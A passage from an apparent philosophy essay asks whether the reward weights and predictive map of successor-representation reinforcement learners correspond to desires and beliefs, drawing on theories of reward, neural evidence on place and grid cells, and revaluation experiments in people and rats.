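Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) note in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* that these effects would not arise if the agent fitted its weights to immediate reward. They also simulated an agent whose frozen map covers only the places that used to hold reward. When a new reward appears elsewhere, the agent has no weight for that place, so the error changes the weights on the old goals. Under some settings the agent then switches to the correct path, although its weights still refer only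 to the old goals. To find out what such an agent values, one would have to inspect its map as well as its weights.

### Other places to look for ends

Since the weights can be inaccurate even as estimates of what brings reward, one might look for the ends in the reward signal. Haas's *Reinforcement learning: A brief guide for philosophers of mind* describes the reward theory of desire, which the philosopher Timothy Schroeder developed and later defended with Nomy Arpaly. On this theory, someone intrinsically desires that her father be happy if her capacity to represent his happiness makes it count as a reward for her. How strongly she wants it depends on the strength of the reward signal. Schroeder limits the theory to intrinsic desires and leaves aside instrumental ones, such as wanting to catch the bus for the sake of the environment.

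Whether the weights w contain the ends of an agent with successor features depends on where its reward comes from. If the agent computes its own reward as φ·w from a designer's list, w is what makes things rewarding, so the ends are in the weights. If the reward comes from outside and the agent fits w to it, the ends are in whatever produces the reward, and w is only a record of them.

Haas prefers a broader theory, on which to desire something is to attribute either subjective reward or expected value to it, below the level of conscious thought. Drinking coffee may be rewarding in itself, whereas grinding the beans has expected value because it leads to coffee. On her theory both attributions are desires, and so would be the value of 0.9 that the agent gives the left turn in the maze. Desires in her sense therefore include ψ·w as well as w, and ψ contains predictions. This seems an advantage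 in a theory of motivation, but it doesn't help identify final ends, since only the attribution of reward picks them out.

Both theories need an account of where reward comes from. In a machine, as Haas says, the researcher designs the reward to convey what the machine should achieve, but no one does this for an animal. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, slides for a talk, de Font-Reaulx (2026) criticizes two proposals. The first identifies reward with innate signals from things such as food, sex and bodily harm. The objection is that science and love would then be mere means to those signals, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that produced them.

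The second proposal identifies reward with the satisfaction of acquired goals, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish. This is closer to the ordinary idea of a final end, but it faces a regress problem. People acquire new goals, presumably by learning, and learning needs a target that determines which changes are improvements. A final goal was supposed to be that target. If the target is another acquired goal, we have to explain how that goal was learned too. Innate rewards could stop the regress, but then the acquired goals would be means again.

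De Font-Reaulx's own solution treats a reward signal as evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, just as light on the retina is evidence about distance. The mind tries to estimate basic value and to get as much of it as possible. His view implies that no particular thing has final value "full stop", so fitted weights would be estimates that also motivate. It fits the belief-like side of the weights better than any other theory here, but the argument for it is still at an early stage. He mentions someone who wants a doughnut, reads "600 calories" and wants it less, although no reward signal has arrived. A Humean can also explain this by saying that the label changes what the person expects from the doughnut, while the weights on pleasure and health stay the same.

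Another possibility is that reward shapes the agent's desires but isn't what the agent desires. The agent desires things represented in its own model of the world, such as food or a finished job. When a reward is higher or lower than expected, learning changes how desirable the agent finds whatever it was representing at the time. This view is the closest to the idea that the weights encode the agent's ends, since each weight attaches to a feature the agent can represent. It also allows for credit going to the wrong thing, as it did when a reward for water raised the weight on food.

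Spurrett argues that preferences could have evolved before anything like belief. He cites as an existence proof a reinforcement learner that stores only finished values. It ranks its available actions in each situation, which is what he means by having preferences. One might object that the learner must represent its situation to rank actions, and so has beliefs. Spurrett replies that telling situations apart is not enough, because a belief-like state must be available when its cue is absent. If he is right, an agent can have preferences without a map or a separate list of weights. The weights would add a distinction between what the agent prefers as a means and what it wants for its own sake, which a ranking of actions doesn't contain.

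### A faulty sensor and a rewritten list

Two damaged agents show how far these theories disagree. Both begin in the original maze, where food is worth 1 and water 0, with fitted weights of (1, 0). In the first agent, the reward sensor becomes faulty and outputs 1 for each unit of water and 0 for food. After enough exploration, the agent's weights settle at (0, 1). In the second, the sensor works, but an engineer overwrites the weights with (0, 1). The agents now have the same map and weights, and both turn right.

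| Where the ends are | Agent with the faulty sensor | Agent with overwritten weights |
|---|---|---|
| In the reward weights | Wants water | Wants water |
| In the reward signal (Schroeder) | Wants water, since water is now what counts as a reward | Still wants food, but acts as if it wanted water |
| In reward or expected value (Haas) | Wants water | Wants food, which is still rewarding, and also water, which it now values |
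| In acquired goals | Still wants food, if it stores the goal apart from the weights | The same, but has a new goal if the weights were the store |
| In basic value (de Font-Reaulx) | Has misleading evidence | Has a corrupted estimate |
| In the agent's model of the world | Has learned to want water | Has come to want water through an outside edit |

Schroeder's theory can distinguish the two agents, which seems right, since one has a broken sensor and the other a tampered memory. But it oddly implies that nothing is wrong with the desires of the agent with the broken sensor, and that the sensor is faulty only by the designer's standard. On the basic value account, both agents are mistaken, which many people would find more natural. For that to be true of the maze agent, something would have to determine what its basic value is. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in a mind, as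 a quantity that regulates motivation, and in this small agent only the signal and the weights could play that role.

The second agent's sensor is sound and it still fits its weights to reward, but its own behaviour keeps it from recovering. Behind Z it finds 0.6 units of food and 0.6 of water. It predicts a reward of 0.6 for the water and receives 0.6 for the food, so the error is zero and the weights stay at (0, 1) for as long as it keeps turning right. A single trip through X would begin to expose the mistake, since the agent would expect no reward there and receive 1.

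As long as the agent keeps fitting its weights to reward, it makes sense to call the rewritten weights an error it hasn't discovered yet. Once the fitting stops, a trip through X no longer changes the weights. The sensor can still report 1 for food, but the agent won't use the report and will keep choosing water. It is then hard to say what the weights would be wrong about, and the case for calling them the agent's ends is strongest.

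## Whether the predictive map is a belief

If the reward weights hold an agent's ends, the predictive map ψ should hold its beliefs. There is a good case that it does, since the map can be right or wrong and the agent corrects it from experience. If someone swapped the contents of X and Y in the example maze, the stored prediction of (0.9, 0) for going left would be false, and the agent would start to correct it on its next trip.

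An agent can also learn a map before it has met any reward. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017), in *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, use this to explain why an animal that explores a chamber for several minutes before its first shock there learns to fear the chamber faster than one that had no time to explore. On their account, the animal learns during those minutes which places lead to which, so a shock in one spot immediately lowers the value of the places that lead to it. Their simulation reproduces the effect. The usual explanation, that exploring lets the animal form a unified memory of the chamber, also fits the finding.

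The map is also separate from the weights, as it was when the maze agent became thirsty. If every weight were 0, every action would have a value of 0, whatever the map predicted. This matches Hume's claim that reason alone never moves anyone to act.

### A wrong prediction about oneself

The stored map can lead to a worse choice when the weights change a lot. Suppose the agent loses all interest in food and wants only water, so its weights go from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The stored map gives left a value of 0 and right a value of 0.54, so the agent turns right, even though going left and then through Y is worth 0.9.

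The mistake comes from the agent's old habit of taking X, which is built into ψ(left). The agent may know what is behind Y. If it were placed in the left-hand room with its new weights, it would compare a value of 0 for X with a value of 1 for Y and go through Y. Its prediction for going left is wrong only about what the agent itself would do next.

Experience won't easily correct this. Each time the agent turns right, it finds what the map predicts behind Z, so there is no error to learn from. It has to go left for some other reason, such as occasionally trying a random direction. With a learning rate of 0.5, and if the agent already knows what is behind Y, the first such trip moves ψ(left) to (0.45, 0.45), which is still worth less than the 0.54 from going right. The second moves it to (0.225, 0.675), after which the agent chooses left.

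For positive weights, the old map gives the wrong turn whenever water is worth more than 1.5 times as much as food. It gave the correct turn for weights of (1, 0.9) because going right was best. The right-hand room has only one door, so the prediction for going right doesn't depend on any later choice.

Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, trace the problem to the way choices depend on each other. The value of turning left now depends on which way the agent will turn at the next junction, which depends on its goals. A stored map is therefore useful for new goals only while the best policy for them resembles the one the map was made under. In their words, information about goals "inseparably infects the map". People often cope when new goals call for a different policy, and a machine can do better by storing predictions for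 several policies, but one map made under one policy is not enough.

The agent therefore fails the condition of free recombination, since its map leads to the wrong choice when combined with some new weights. It may also fail the condition of separate content. An agent trained in the same maze to want water would have learned (0, 0.9) for going left. Both maps would be accurate when learned and would differ only because the agents wanted different things, so anyone who knew the maze could work out from a map what its owner used to want.

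### Beliefs about one's own conduct

Someone who thinks the predictive map is a belief can reply that a belief about one's own conduct is still a belief. Suppose a man's evenings in town have always ended at the casino. He has lost all interest in gambling, but he still expects to end up there if he goes to town, so he stays at home. His expectation comes from his old desires and is out of date, but it is still a belief about what he would do, not a wish to gamble.

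An agent that has the same map but chooses differently supports this reply. The choices of Tsurumi and Morita's agents lag behind changes in their weights. If the maze agent worked like this, it would go on taking X for some time after it stopped wanting food. Its prediction of (0.9, 0) for going left would then be true, and turning right would be the better choice, because going left would only lead it to food it didn't want. The same prediction is false of the original agent because that agent would act differently in the left-hand room. The truth of a belief about one's own behaviour should depend in this way on what one would do.

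But treating the map as a belief in this way requires giving up the free recombination of beliefs and desires. An agent's choices depend on what it wants, so a true belief about those choices can't stay fixed while its desires change. To decide well, the agent needs to know what would happen if it went left and then through Y, whether or not it expects to do so. The map instead contains a prediction of which option the agent will choose.

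Another reply treats the policy as something like an intention, distinct from both belief and desire. A rule such as "in the left-hand room, take X" settles in advance what to do, much as an intention does. People form intentions because of what they want, but an intention can outlast the desire. A woman who signed up for a year of evening classes because she wanted to learn Italian may keep going for weeks after she has lost interest. On this view, the agent has desires in w and something like an intention in its policy, and ψ predicts what will happen given the world and that intention. A Humean might hope to reduce the intention to a desire combined with a belief, but the agent's present desires and beliefs would not be enough, because the policy came from weights that the agent no longer has.

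The comparison with intention suits some agents better than others. Someone who intends to do a thing does not reconsider it at every step. An agent that picks the action with the largest ψ·w reconsiders in every room, so it drops its old rule for the left-hand room as soon as the weights change. The old intention remains only as the prediction, in ψ(left), that the agent will carry it out. The comparison is closer for an agent with a separately stored policy, because that agent keeps following the old rule.

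### Impatience and the order of events

Even if the policy never changed, ψ would not be a pure prediction. An agent that goes left finds one unit of food, but ψ contains 0.9 because of the discount factor γ. Carvalho and colleagues introduce discounting to describe an agent that prioritizes immediate reward. On that description, discounting is a preference, so ψ includes a preference as well as predictions.

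The weights cannot represent the agent's impatience. Suppose an agent can have 0.6 units of food on its next step or 1 unit on the step after. With γ at 0.9, the two options count as 0.6 and 0.9, so it waits. With γ at 0.5, they count as 0.6 and 0.5, so it takes the smaller portion. Raising or lowering the weight on food would multiply both values by the same number and leave their order unchanged. Two agents that agree about where the food is and want only food can therefore choose differently because their maps differ.

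The discount can be read as a belief. Carvalho and colleagues describe a close relative of the successor representation, the successor model, which multiplies M by 1 − γ so that each row becomes a probability distribution over future states. Each row gives the chance of finding the agent in each state when its journey stops, if it has a 1 − γ chance of stopping at each step. On this reading, 0.9 is the amount of food the agent should expect if it has a one-in-ten chance of being stopped before it reaches the door. But the example maze has no such risk, so the belief would be false, and the agent could never discover this because the learning rule corrects ψ but leaves γ where the designer set it. That counts in favour of calling the discount a preference.

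An agent could also store several maps with different discounts. Stachenfeld and colleagues suggest that the brain does this, since the regions of space to which individual cells respond get larger from one end of the hippocampus to the other. An animal with several maps could use a short-range or long-range one as needed, and its patience would then depend on which map it used.

Because ψ is a sum over time, it also loses the order of events. Food on the first step and water on the second give (1, 0.9), and so does a single stop with one unit of food and 0.9 units of water. An agent that had to drink before it ate could not tell from ψ which path was suitable. In a small world with a complete table M, someone could recover the table of single steps T, since M = T(I − γT)⁻¹ implies that T = (I + γM)⁻¹M. But the recovered T would describe only the steps taken under the old policy, so in the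 maze it would give zero probability to going through Y. The two numbers for food and water do not contain enough information to recover even this T.

The map contains predictions for going left and for going right, but none for going left and then through Y. Stachenfeld and colleagues treat this as a tradeoff for speed, because averaging over all later sequences of actions gives a long-range prediction in a single step. They suggest combining the successor representation with step-by-step planning, which they don't expect it to replace. The agent would simulate a few steps and then use the stored predictions for what lies beyond. In the maze, one simulated step would be enough, since the agent would imagine itself in the left-hand room and compare the two doors.

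### A map made under a default policy

Piray and Daw propose a different repair, a model called linear reinforcement learning that builds on earlier work in control engineering. In this model, the agent makes its map under a default policy that stays the same when its goals change. The default might be to choose at random among the available moves.

A random default doesn't help if the agent goes on using the map in the old way. A successor map made by wandering at random through the maze predicts (0.45, 0.45) for left and (0.54, 0.54) for right, so the agent turns right for any positive weights, including (1, 0). The model therefore also changes the calculation of value. It charges the agent a penalty at each step for departing from the default policy. The penalty is a constant λ multiplied by a standard measure of how far the agent's action probabilities are from the default ones. With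 this penalty, the best achievable values v* follow from a formula with no search in it:

exp(v*/λ) = M P exp(r/λ)

Here r lists the rewards at the goals, where trips end, and P gives the probability of stepping from each non-goal place directly into each goal under the default policy. M is now the *default representation*, which connects the places the agent passes through on the way to a goal.

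The formula works because it averages exponentials. Take weights of (0, 1) and λ = 0.1, and let it cost nothing to pass through a room. A random choice in the left-hand room leads half the time to X, with a reward of 0, and half the time to Y, with a reward of 1. The average of e⁰ and e¹⁰ is about 11,014, and nearly all of it comes from Y. Converted back into a value, it is 0.93, close to the 1 that Y is worth. The right-hand room has a value of 0.6, or about 403 before conversion. The agent chooses between them in proportion to 11,014 and 403, so it goes left 96% of the time. The same map also works for the agent's other weights:

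| Weights (food, water) | Best first move | Successor map learned while seeking food | Successor map from random wandering | Default representation, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Left | Left | Right | Left, 96% of the time |
| (1, 0.9) | Right | Right | Right | Right, 86% of the time |
| (0, 1) | Left | Right | Right | Left, 96% of the time |

When λ is 1, the penalty is so strong that the agent with weights of (0, 1) goes left barely more than half the time. Piray and Daw tested the model on a seven-level decision tree with random costs, and its average cost was close to the lowest possible. In a 10 × 10 maze, the model used a single stored map to find the shortest path between every pair of places.

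This map is more plausibly a neutral belief than the successor map is. It describes what would happen if the agent wandered at random, which depends on the maze and not on what the agent used to want. Since the agent doesn't actually wander at random, the map is a belief about a hypothetical case. Such beliefs are ordinary. For example, a walker can know that a random path through a wood would probably end at the river without planning to take one.

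But costs along the way get into the map. The full definition is

M = (diag(exp(−r_N/λ)) − T_N)⁻¹

where T_N holds the chances of moving between the places that the agent passes through, and r_N holds the rewards of those places, usually negative. Suppose the left-hand room is cold and the agent dislikes the cold enough to count it as −0.5. With λ still at 0.1, the entry in M for the left-hand room falls from 1 to about 0.007. The value of going left falls from 0.93 to 0.43, and the agent sensibly turns right. If it then stops minding the cold, M has to change, although the maze is just as it was.

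Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, show that each entry of the default representation mixes probability with reward. The entry is a sum over all the paths from one place to another, where each path contributes its probability multiplied by the exponential of its total reward divided by λ. You can't tell from a small entry alone whether the paths are unlikely or unpleasant. The paper also extends the idea to features, with a vector of weights as in successor features, and says that the result counts rewards along the way as part of the environment's dynamics. The weights can express any change in the rewards at the goals, but if a reward along the way changes, the agent has to relearn its predictions.

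More recent work has the same limit. *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Esterhuysen and Jonsson, 2026) shrinks the table to one column for each place where a trip can end. In the maze without penalties, the row for the left-hand room is (0.5, 0.5, 0) for X, Y and Z, which are the probabilities of ending up behind each door if the agent chooses at random. When the room is cold, the row becomes (0.0034, 0.0034, 0), and these numbers are no longer the probabilities of anything. The table still gives the best values for any rewards at the three doors, as long as how much the agent dislikes the cold stays the same.

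The map also still reflects impatience, even though the model doesn't discount. In most of their simulations, Piray and Daw give every step the same penalty c. The formula for M then becomes that of a successor representation under the default policy, apart from a constant factor, with exp(−c/λ) in place of γ. With λ at 1, a penalty of 0.1 per step acts like a discount factor of about 0.905.

Piray and Daw offer ways to limit this problem. They treat distinct outcomes such as food or a shock as goals, and build only things like the effort of walking into the map. They also show how to turn any place into a goal, or change the penalty for any place, with a correction to the stored table that takes little computation. An agent that uses these corrections can act well after its feelings about the cold change, but it does so by editing its map, and a change of ends should not require that.

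The model can also be wrong about the world, because its basic form assumes that the agent can determine where each step leads. Piray and Daw construct a task in which one action leads to a state where any move brings +10 or −10 with equal probability, and another leads to a state that is better on average. The model picks the first action because it assumes the agent can get the +10. In effect, it has a false belief that the agent can control a coin toss, and that belief did not come from observation. Piray and Daw predict that people will either make more mistakes in such a task or fall back on slower planning, but they knew of no test of this prediction.

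An agent's past goals can also influence its behaviour through the default policy. If the agent gradually adjusts its default to match what it usually does, the default comes to favour its habits. In one simulation, the agent trained for 1,000 trips to a goal in one of four rooms. The learned default helped when the goal moved within that room. When the goal moved to a different room, the agent tended to enter the old room first and did worse than an agent with a random default.

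A learned default can drive behaviour even when the agent wants nothing. In an experiment that Piray and Daw model, rats learned that a signal came with a certain food, and separately learned to press a lever for that food. The signal later made them favour that lever, even after they had eaten their fill. The model reproduces this because the default policy is best when no reward is at stake. Piray and Daw introduced a penalty for departing from the default to make planning easy to compute. A Humean who holds that every action needs a desire could still call the penalty a desire to do the usual thing, but that desire would be separate from the rewards of food and water.

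### Place cells and grid cells

Evidence from the brain bears on whether animals have maps that depend on their own behaviour. Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular place. The standard view was long that together they mark the animal's location. Stachenfeld and colleagues propose that each cell stands for a place the animal may visit, and fires according to how many discounted visits to that place the animal can expect from where it is now. The cells firing at one moment then correspond to a row of M, and the places where one cell fires, its place field, correspond to a column.

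Several findings fit the proposal. When rats run along a track repeatedly in one direction, place fields stretch against the direction of travel, as they should if a cell starts to fire when the rat is about to reach its place. When a barrier forces rats to take a detour, the fields near the barrier change much more than those further away. In a study by Hollup and colleagues, rats swam round a ring-shaped pool to a hidden platform where they could rest. The segment with the platform had the most place fields, and the segment just before it had the second most.

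According to Stachenfeld and colleagues, the platform affects the map only through behaviour. Place fields should not shift as soon as a reward appears, but only as the animal changes its route and gains experience of the new one. A belief about where one is going should respond to a change in desire in the same way. But they supplied the policy in their simulation, with rats that never swam backwards and that lingered near the platform, so the result shows that such behaviour would be enough to produce the pattern, not that it did. The model also implies larger fields near the reward, but Hollup and colleagues found fields of roughly the same size everywhere. Reward might also affect place cells more directly. *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs* (2026) reports the common view that the lateral entorhinal cortex, which feeds the hippocampus, carries information about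 objects and rewards. If it does, some of what place cells represent could be closer to an evaluation than to a prediction.

Grid cells, in the neighbouring medial entorhinal cortex, fire at regularly spaced points across an area, and their firing depends much less on behaviour. Piray and Daw cite an experiment by Derdikman and colleagues in which walls that formed a hairpin maze changed the cells' firing patterns. When rats ran the same hairpin route without the walls, the patterns stayed like those for the open space. In another study, a box the shape of the rat's home cage changed the patterns. Replacing the box with the actual home cage changed how the rats behaved but did not change the patterns further.

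Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed that grid cells encode a compressed form of the successor representation, which should change with the animal's habits. These results are evidence against that and for Piray and Daw's suggestion that grid cells encode a map made under a fixed default policy. Even this map may partly reflect value. Piray and Daw mention evidence that grid cells are slightly sensitive to reward in ways that behaviour doesn't explain, and suggest that costs inside the map might account for it.

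Researchers have begun to look for predictive maps in other regions. *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* (2026) models the subiculum, which receives signals from the hippocampus, as a successor map over place cells. The model learns from recorded paths of rodents, which tend to stay close to the walls. The learned map therefore includes that tendency from the start, and would presumably differ for an animal that liked open ground.

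### A map that outlasts a change of mind

The casino example assumed that a man's expectations about himself could lag behind his desires. In the model of addiction by Shimomura and colleagues, this lag becomes permanent. The drinker's map formed before he began to resist and no longer updates, so it still predicts that he will walk to the beer without hanging back. At a discount of 0.97 per step, the map gives the beer a discounted nearness of 0.76 when he sets out. The correct figure is about 0.35, because he now hangs back three times out of four at each step.

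Besides unsettling the weight, the frozen map makes resistance less effective. Resistance lowers the value of whatever sets off the routine, such as the end of the working day, by less than it would in an ordinary learner with no map. Punishment can have no effect at all. Shimomura and colleagues add a penalty of 2 just after the beer, which brings the total value of arriving at the bar to 1 − 0.97 × 2 = −0.94. An ordinary learner comes to give the whole routine a negative value. The drinker with the frozen map doesn't, because his map contains only the nearness of the beer, which is 0 after he has drunk it. The learning rule multiplies each correction to the weight by that nearness, so the penalty doesn't change the weight.

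One might doubt that a map which ignores so much evidence is a belief, but it doesn't behave like a desire either. If the beer became worthless to the drinker, his one weight would fall to 0 and the map would give him no reason to go to the pub. The map is more like a fixed expectation that he will do as he has always done. It doesn't change when he decides to stop, or on any evening when he acts on that decision.

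The effect depends on the map being both simple and frozen. When Shimomura and colleagues let the map update slowly, the surprise of the reward at the bar shrank over 200 attempts to resist. The surprise also did not persist when the map was frozen but had a separate number for each of the ten steps, because the agent could give the early steps negative weights and so allow for its own delays. Their simulations start with the rigid map already in place, so they explain why stopping would be hard for a drinker with such a map, but not why long-term drinking would produce one.

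## Revaluation experiments in people and animals

An agent with a successor map should adapt at once to some changes and miss others, so psychologists can look for such maps in people and animals with revaluation tests. They let a subject learn a task, change one part of it, and check whether the subject's choices change immediately. Because each test changes only one part, it is relevant to separate revision, the condition that new information about the world changes only the map and a change in goals changes only the weights.

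The subject must learn about the change separately from the rest of the task. If a rat keeps running the whole maze after the experimenter has moved the food, even a learner that stores only finished values will eventually correct itself. So the experimenter places the rat next to the change, lets it discover what is different, and then returns it to the start. To choose well on its next run, the rat must combine what it just learned with what it already knew about reaching that place.

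### Three tests in the example maze

Suppose the reward in the example maze is 0.5 behind door X, 0 behind Y and 0.6 behind Z, and the agent describes the maze by its places. It has learned to prefer X to Y, so its map for going left predicts 0.9 discounted visits to the place behind X and none to the place behind Y. Left is worth 0.45 and right 0.54, so it turns right. An experimenter then makes one of three changes, each of which makes left the better turn:

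- In reward revaluation, the reward behind X rises to 1. The agent discovers this when the experimenter puts it down there.
- In transition revaluation, door X now leads to the place that used to be behind Z, and door Z to the place that used to be behind X. Each place keeps its reward. The agent discovers the swap by going through the doors from the two middle rooms.
- In policy revaluation, the reward behind Y rises from 0 to 1, and the agent discovers this behind Y. Its old rule for the left-hand room, to take X, is now out of date.

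The table gives the values of left and right that each kind of learner computes when it is back at the start.

| Test | Finished values | Planner | Successor map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.45 and 0.54, turns right | 0.9 and 0.54, turns left | 0.9 and 0.54, turns left |
| Transition | 0.45 and 0.54, turns right | 0.54 and 0.45, turns left | 0.45 and 0.54, turns right |
| Policy | 0.45 and 0.54, turns right | 0.9 and 0.54, turns left | 0.45 and 0.54, turns right |

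The learner with finished values fails all three tests because it has made no trip from the start since the change. The planner passes all three, and the successor learner passes only reward revaluation. After the doors change over, the successor learner corrects its predictions for the two middle rooms, but it still predicts that turning left at the start leads to the old place. After the reward behind Y rises, it has the right weight for that place but predicts zero visits there, so their product is zero.

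### Two experiments with people

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) ran tests of this kind on people in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*. In Experiment 1, 58 people watched sequences without choosing anything. Each of two starting items led to its own second item, then to its own third item and a reward. People then saw only the later parts of the sequences, with a change. In reward revaluation, the two rewards swapped places. In transition revaluation, the third items swapped places, each keeping its reward. Either way, the starting item that had led to the larger reward now led to the smaller one, though nobody had seen a whole sequence since the change. Before and after the change, the experimenters asked people which starting item they preferred.

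People's preferences shifted by an average of 0.52 after reward revaluation, 0.45 after transition revaluation and 0.03 in a control condition, where nothing should have reversed them. A learner with finished values would have stayed near the control level in both revaluation conditions, and a pure successor learner would have shifted only after the reward change. People shifted a great deal in both, and a little more after the reward change.

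In Experiment 2, people chose their own way through a castle, and the experimenters recorded whether they switched their first choice after a change made a different one best. This experiment added policy revaluation. The rate of switching was 66% after reward revaluation, 47% after transition revaluation, 50% after policy revaluation and 8% in the control condition. This order fits the successor map's predictions, since the rates were lowest, apart from the control, after transition and policy revaluation, the two changes the map cannot adjust to.

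No single type of learner explains these figures. Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen (2024) simulate the first experiment in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* and explain why a mixture of planning and finished values does not account for them either. Finished values fail equally after either kind of change, so adding them to planning would lower both scores by the same amount. To explain why people find a change in transitions harder than a change in rewards, Momennejad and colleagues proposed a hybrid model in which people partly plan and partly rely on a successor map.

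Subtracting the control rate of 8%, a measure of switching that the changes did not cause, allows a rough estimate of the successor map's contribution. After this correction, people in the castle adjusted to a transition change about two-thirds as often as to a reward change, and to a policy change about 72% as often. In the first experiment, the figure for transition changes was 86%. A pure successor learner would have scored about zero in each case and a pure planner 100%. The results are therefore good evidence that people do not rely only on a successor map, but weaker evidence that they have one at all, because that conclusion depends on the modest gap between the conditions.

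The hybrid also raises a question about belief, because someone who plans with up-to-date steps but keeps an out-of-date summary has two conflicting predictions of the same future. Philosophers are familiar with such conflicts in people. A commuter who has heard that a bridge is closed, and would say so if asked, may still set off towards it. She believes the bridge is closed but has not yet worked out what that means for her route.

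### Changed rewards and changed ends

The commuter's mistake is compatible with Hume's picture. In transition revaluation, the learner gets new information about the world. This requires a change to the map but not to the weights, and part of the map stays out of date. A Humean can call this a failure to reason from one belief to another, and Hume never said people always succeed at that.

Policy revaluation is a more awkward case for the division between belief and desire. Only the rewards change, and the successor learner updates its reward weights correctly, but it keeps making the wrong turn until its map changes too. If the change in reward is a change in the agent's ends, then revising the ends without the map doesn't correct the behavior, even if the map is a belief about the agent's own conduct.

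But presumably no one's ends changed in the castle, since people wanted as much reward as they could get both before and after. They learned that a certain room held more of it than they had thought, which is a fact about the room. The weight on a place works like an entry in the trader's price list, which can be mistaken. If a person instead described rooms by how much money they contain, the weight on money would stay the same throughout, and even reward revaluation would change only the map. So these experiments can show that people store what rooms lead to separately from what rooms are worth, but not that they store a room's worth as a desire.

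Reward devaluation in animals comes closer to a change of ends. For instance, an experimenter may let a rat eat its fill of the food it has been working for. The food is still where it was, but the rat wants it less. Damage to one part of the striatum, a deep brain region involved in learning from reward, stops rats from adjusting to devaluation. Damage to a neighbouring part leaves rats able to adjust even after long training that would normally make them inflexible. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* suggests that the part needed for adjusting holds values computed from a successor map and the neighbouring part holds finished values.

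The suggestion fits the effects of the damage, but so does a planner in place of the successor map, because both would pass a test that changes only the value of the food. The paper notes that the experiments linking the striatum and dopamine to flexible choice all use very short tasks of this type. The clearest test of whether the map can adjust to new goals would change what an animal wants and also make a different later choice best.

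### Updating the map by replay

The same paper simulates three ways of learning a successor map and runs all three kinds of test on each, using mazes on a 10 × 10 grid. The simplest method updates the map one step of experience at a time. In a test of latent learning, which means learning a maze's layout before it contains any reward, the simulated agent wandered for 25,000 steps. The experimenters then put a reward of 10 in one square and placed the agent there 20 times. When they returned it to the start, it had the right values for the shortest path to the reward.

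The agent failed a detour test. After it learned a path to a reward, a wall blocked the path. The agent met the wall 40 times, always from the square next to it. It updated its map for that square but not for the squares that led there, so from the starting square it still headed for the wall.

A second type of agent stores the single steps and recomputes the map before each choice. It passes the detour test, because the missing step drops out of every prediction that depended on it. But the calculation uses the agent's record of which way it usually goes. After the agent had learned to go to a reward of 10 from two starting points, a reward of 20 appeared in another corner, and the agent learned about it by starting in that corner. From the original start, it still headed for the smaller reward, because its old habits led away from the corner.

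To compute the map for the best way of behaving, the agent would need to know which action is best in each place, so it would have to consult the rewards while building the map. The simulations rule this out by design, because they assume that the brain predicts future states before it attaches reward to them. This assumption is close to the Humean division between belief and desire, applied to how the brain is organized, and it directly explains why the agent cannot solve policy revaluation.

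The third agent overcomes the limit by storing the state, action and result of each step and replaying randomly chosen steps while it rests. For each replayed step, it corrects the map as if its next action had been the best one under its *current* weights, whatever it actually did next. After 10,000 replayed steps, the map leads the agent to the larger reward, and the agent passes all three kinds of test.

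This agent does well because it uses its weights to update its map, choosing which future to predict based on what is now worth pursuing. One could describe this as the agent working out what it will do given what it wants, which is a reasonable way to form such a belief. But the update that makes the agent flexible also violates separate revision, because a change in the weights changes the map without any new information about the layout.

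Replay also gives the theory a testable prediction. With too little rest, the agent behaves like the simplest successor learner, which still adapts to reward changes, whereas an agent that uses replay to update values directly fails all three tests. The simulations ran each test 500 times. Any model that failed a test did so under every setting of its learning rates and other parameters that the researchers tried, so the failures come from what the model stores.

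Evidence on rest and time is consistent with replay but does not rule out other explanations. When researchers disrupted sharp-wave ripples, bursts of hippocampal activity during which replay occurs, rats were slower to learn a route through an unchanging maze. But the same disruption would also slow a learner that replayed finished values. In people, extra time before a decision helped in a task much like policy revaluation, whereas a distracting task at the moment of choice did not affect reward revaluation. These results would be expected if people can quickly take a changed reward into account but need time to work out a changed plan, whether by replay or by planning.

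The animal evidence on detours is weaker than its reputation suggests. Tolman and Honzik's classic experiment, which blocked one of the paths rats could take through a maze, gave mixed results. Later studies found that animals choose the shortest way round a new barrier, but the animals usually met the barrier on a run from the start, so even a simple successor learner could have corrected its predictions along the way. Studies of shortcuts avoid this problem, but exploration or visible landmarks could explain their results. The evidence from people is stronger. Simon and Daw compared models with people's choices in a maze that kept changing, and a planning model fitted much better than the simplest successor learner.

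Behaviour alone cannot show whether a wrong choice came from a wrong prediction. In *Neural evidence for the successor representation in choice evaluation*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2021) therefore scanned people with fMRI, which tracks blood-flow changes that accompany neural activity. The participants did a task in which a successor map would lead to particular mistakes about what comes several steps later. While they weighed their options, the researchers decoded from sensory cortex which upcoming states they were anticipating. The mistaken choices that the map implies were accompanied by matching mistakes in the anticipated states.

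This is the best evidence here that the map acts as a belief. If people chose badly only because they wanted the wrong thing, we would not expect them to anticipate the wrong states too. The study is a preprint, and a link between two kinds of error does not prove that one causes the other. The mistaken anticipation could also come from either a stored map or another process that makes the same mistakes, and the study can't distinguish between them.

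### Two rival explanations

People might have no successor map and just learn about rewards faster than about transitions. Suppose a planner in the first experiment sees each change three times, with rewards of 10 and 1 for the two sequences and no discounting. If its learning rate for rewards is 0.5, swapping the rewards lowers its estimate for the starting item that used to lead to 10 to 2.125 and raises the other to 8.875, so its preference reverses. If its learning rate for transitions is 0.2, then after the transitions are swapped it still gives the old third item a probability of 0.512, so it values the starting item that used to lead to 10 at 5.6 and the other at 5.4. This planner stores every step separately and has no summary of the future, but its choices are hard to tell from those of a successor learner.

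Policy revaluation can distinguish the two explanations because only rewards change in it. A planner that learns about rewards quickly should do as well after a policy change as after any other reward change. In the castle task, the rates were 50% after a policy change and 66% after a reward change. This counts against the rival explanation, although it doesn't rule out a planner that also has trouble reconsidering a later choice. The difference matters philosophically because, if the rival were right, the experiments would show an agent that updates its beliefs about single steps at its own pace, and those beliefs would be free of old habits. They would not show a map that contains such habits.

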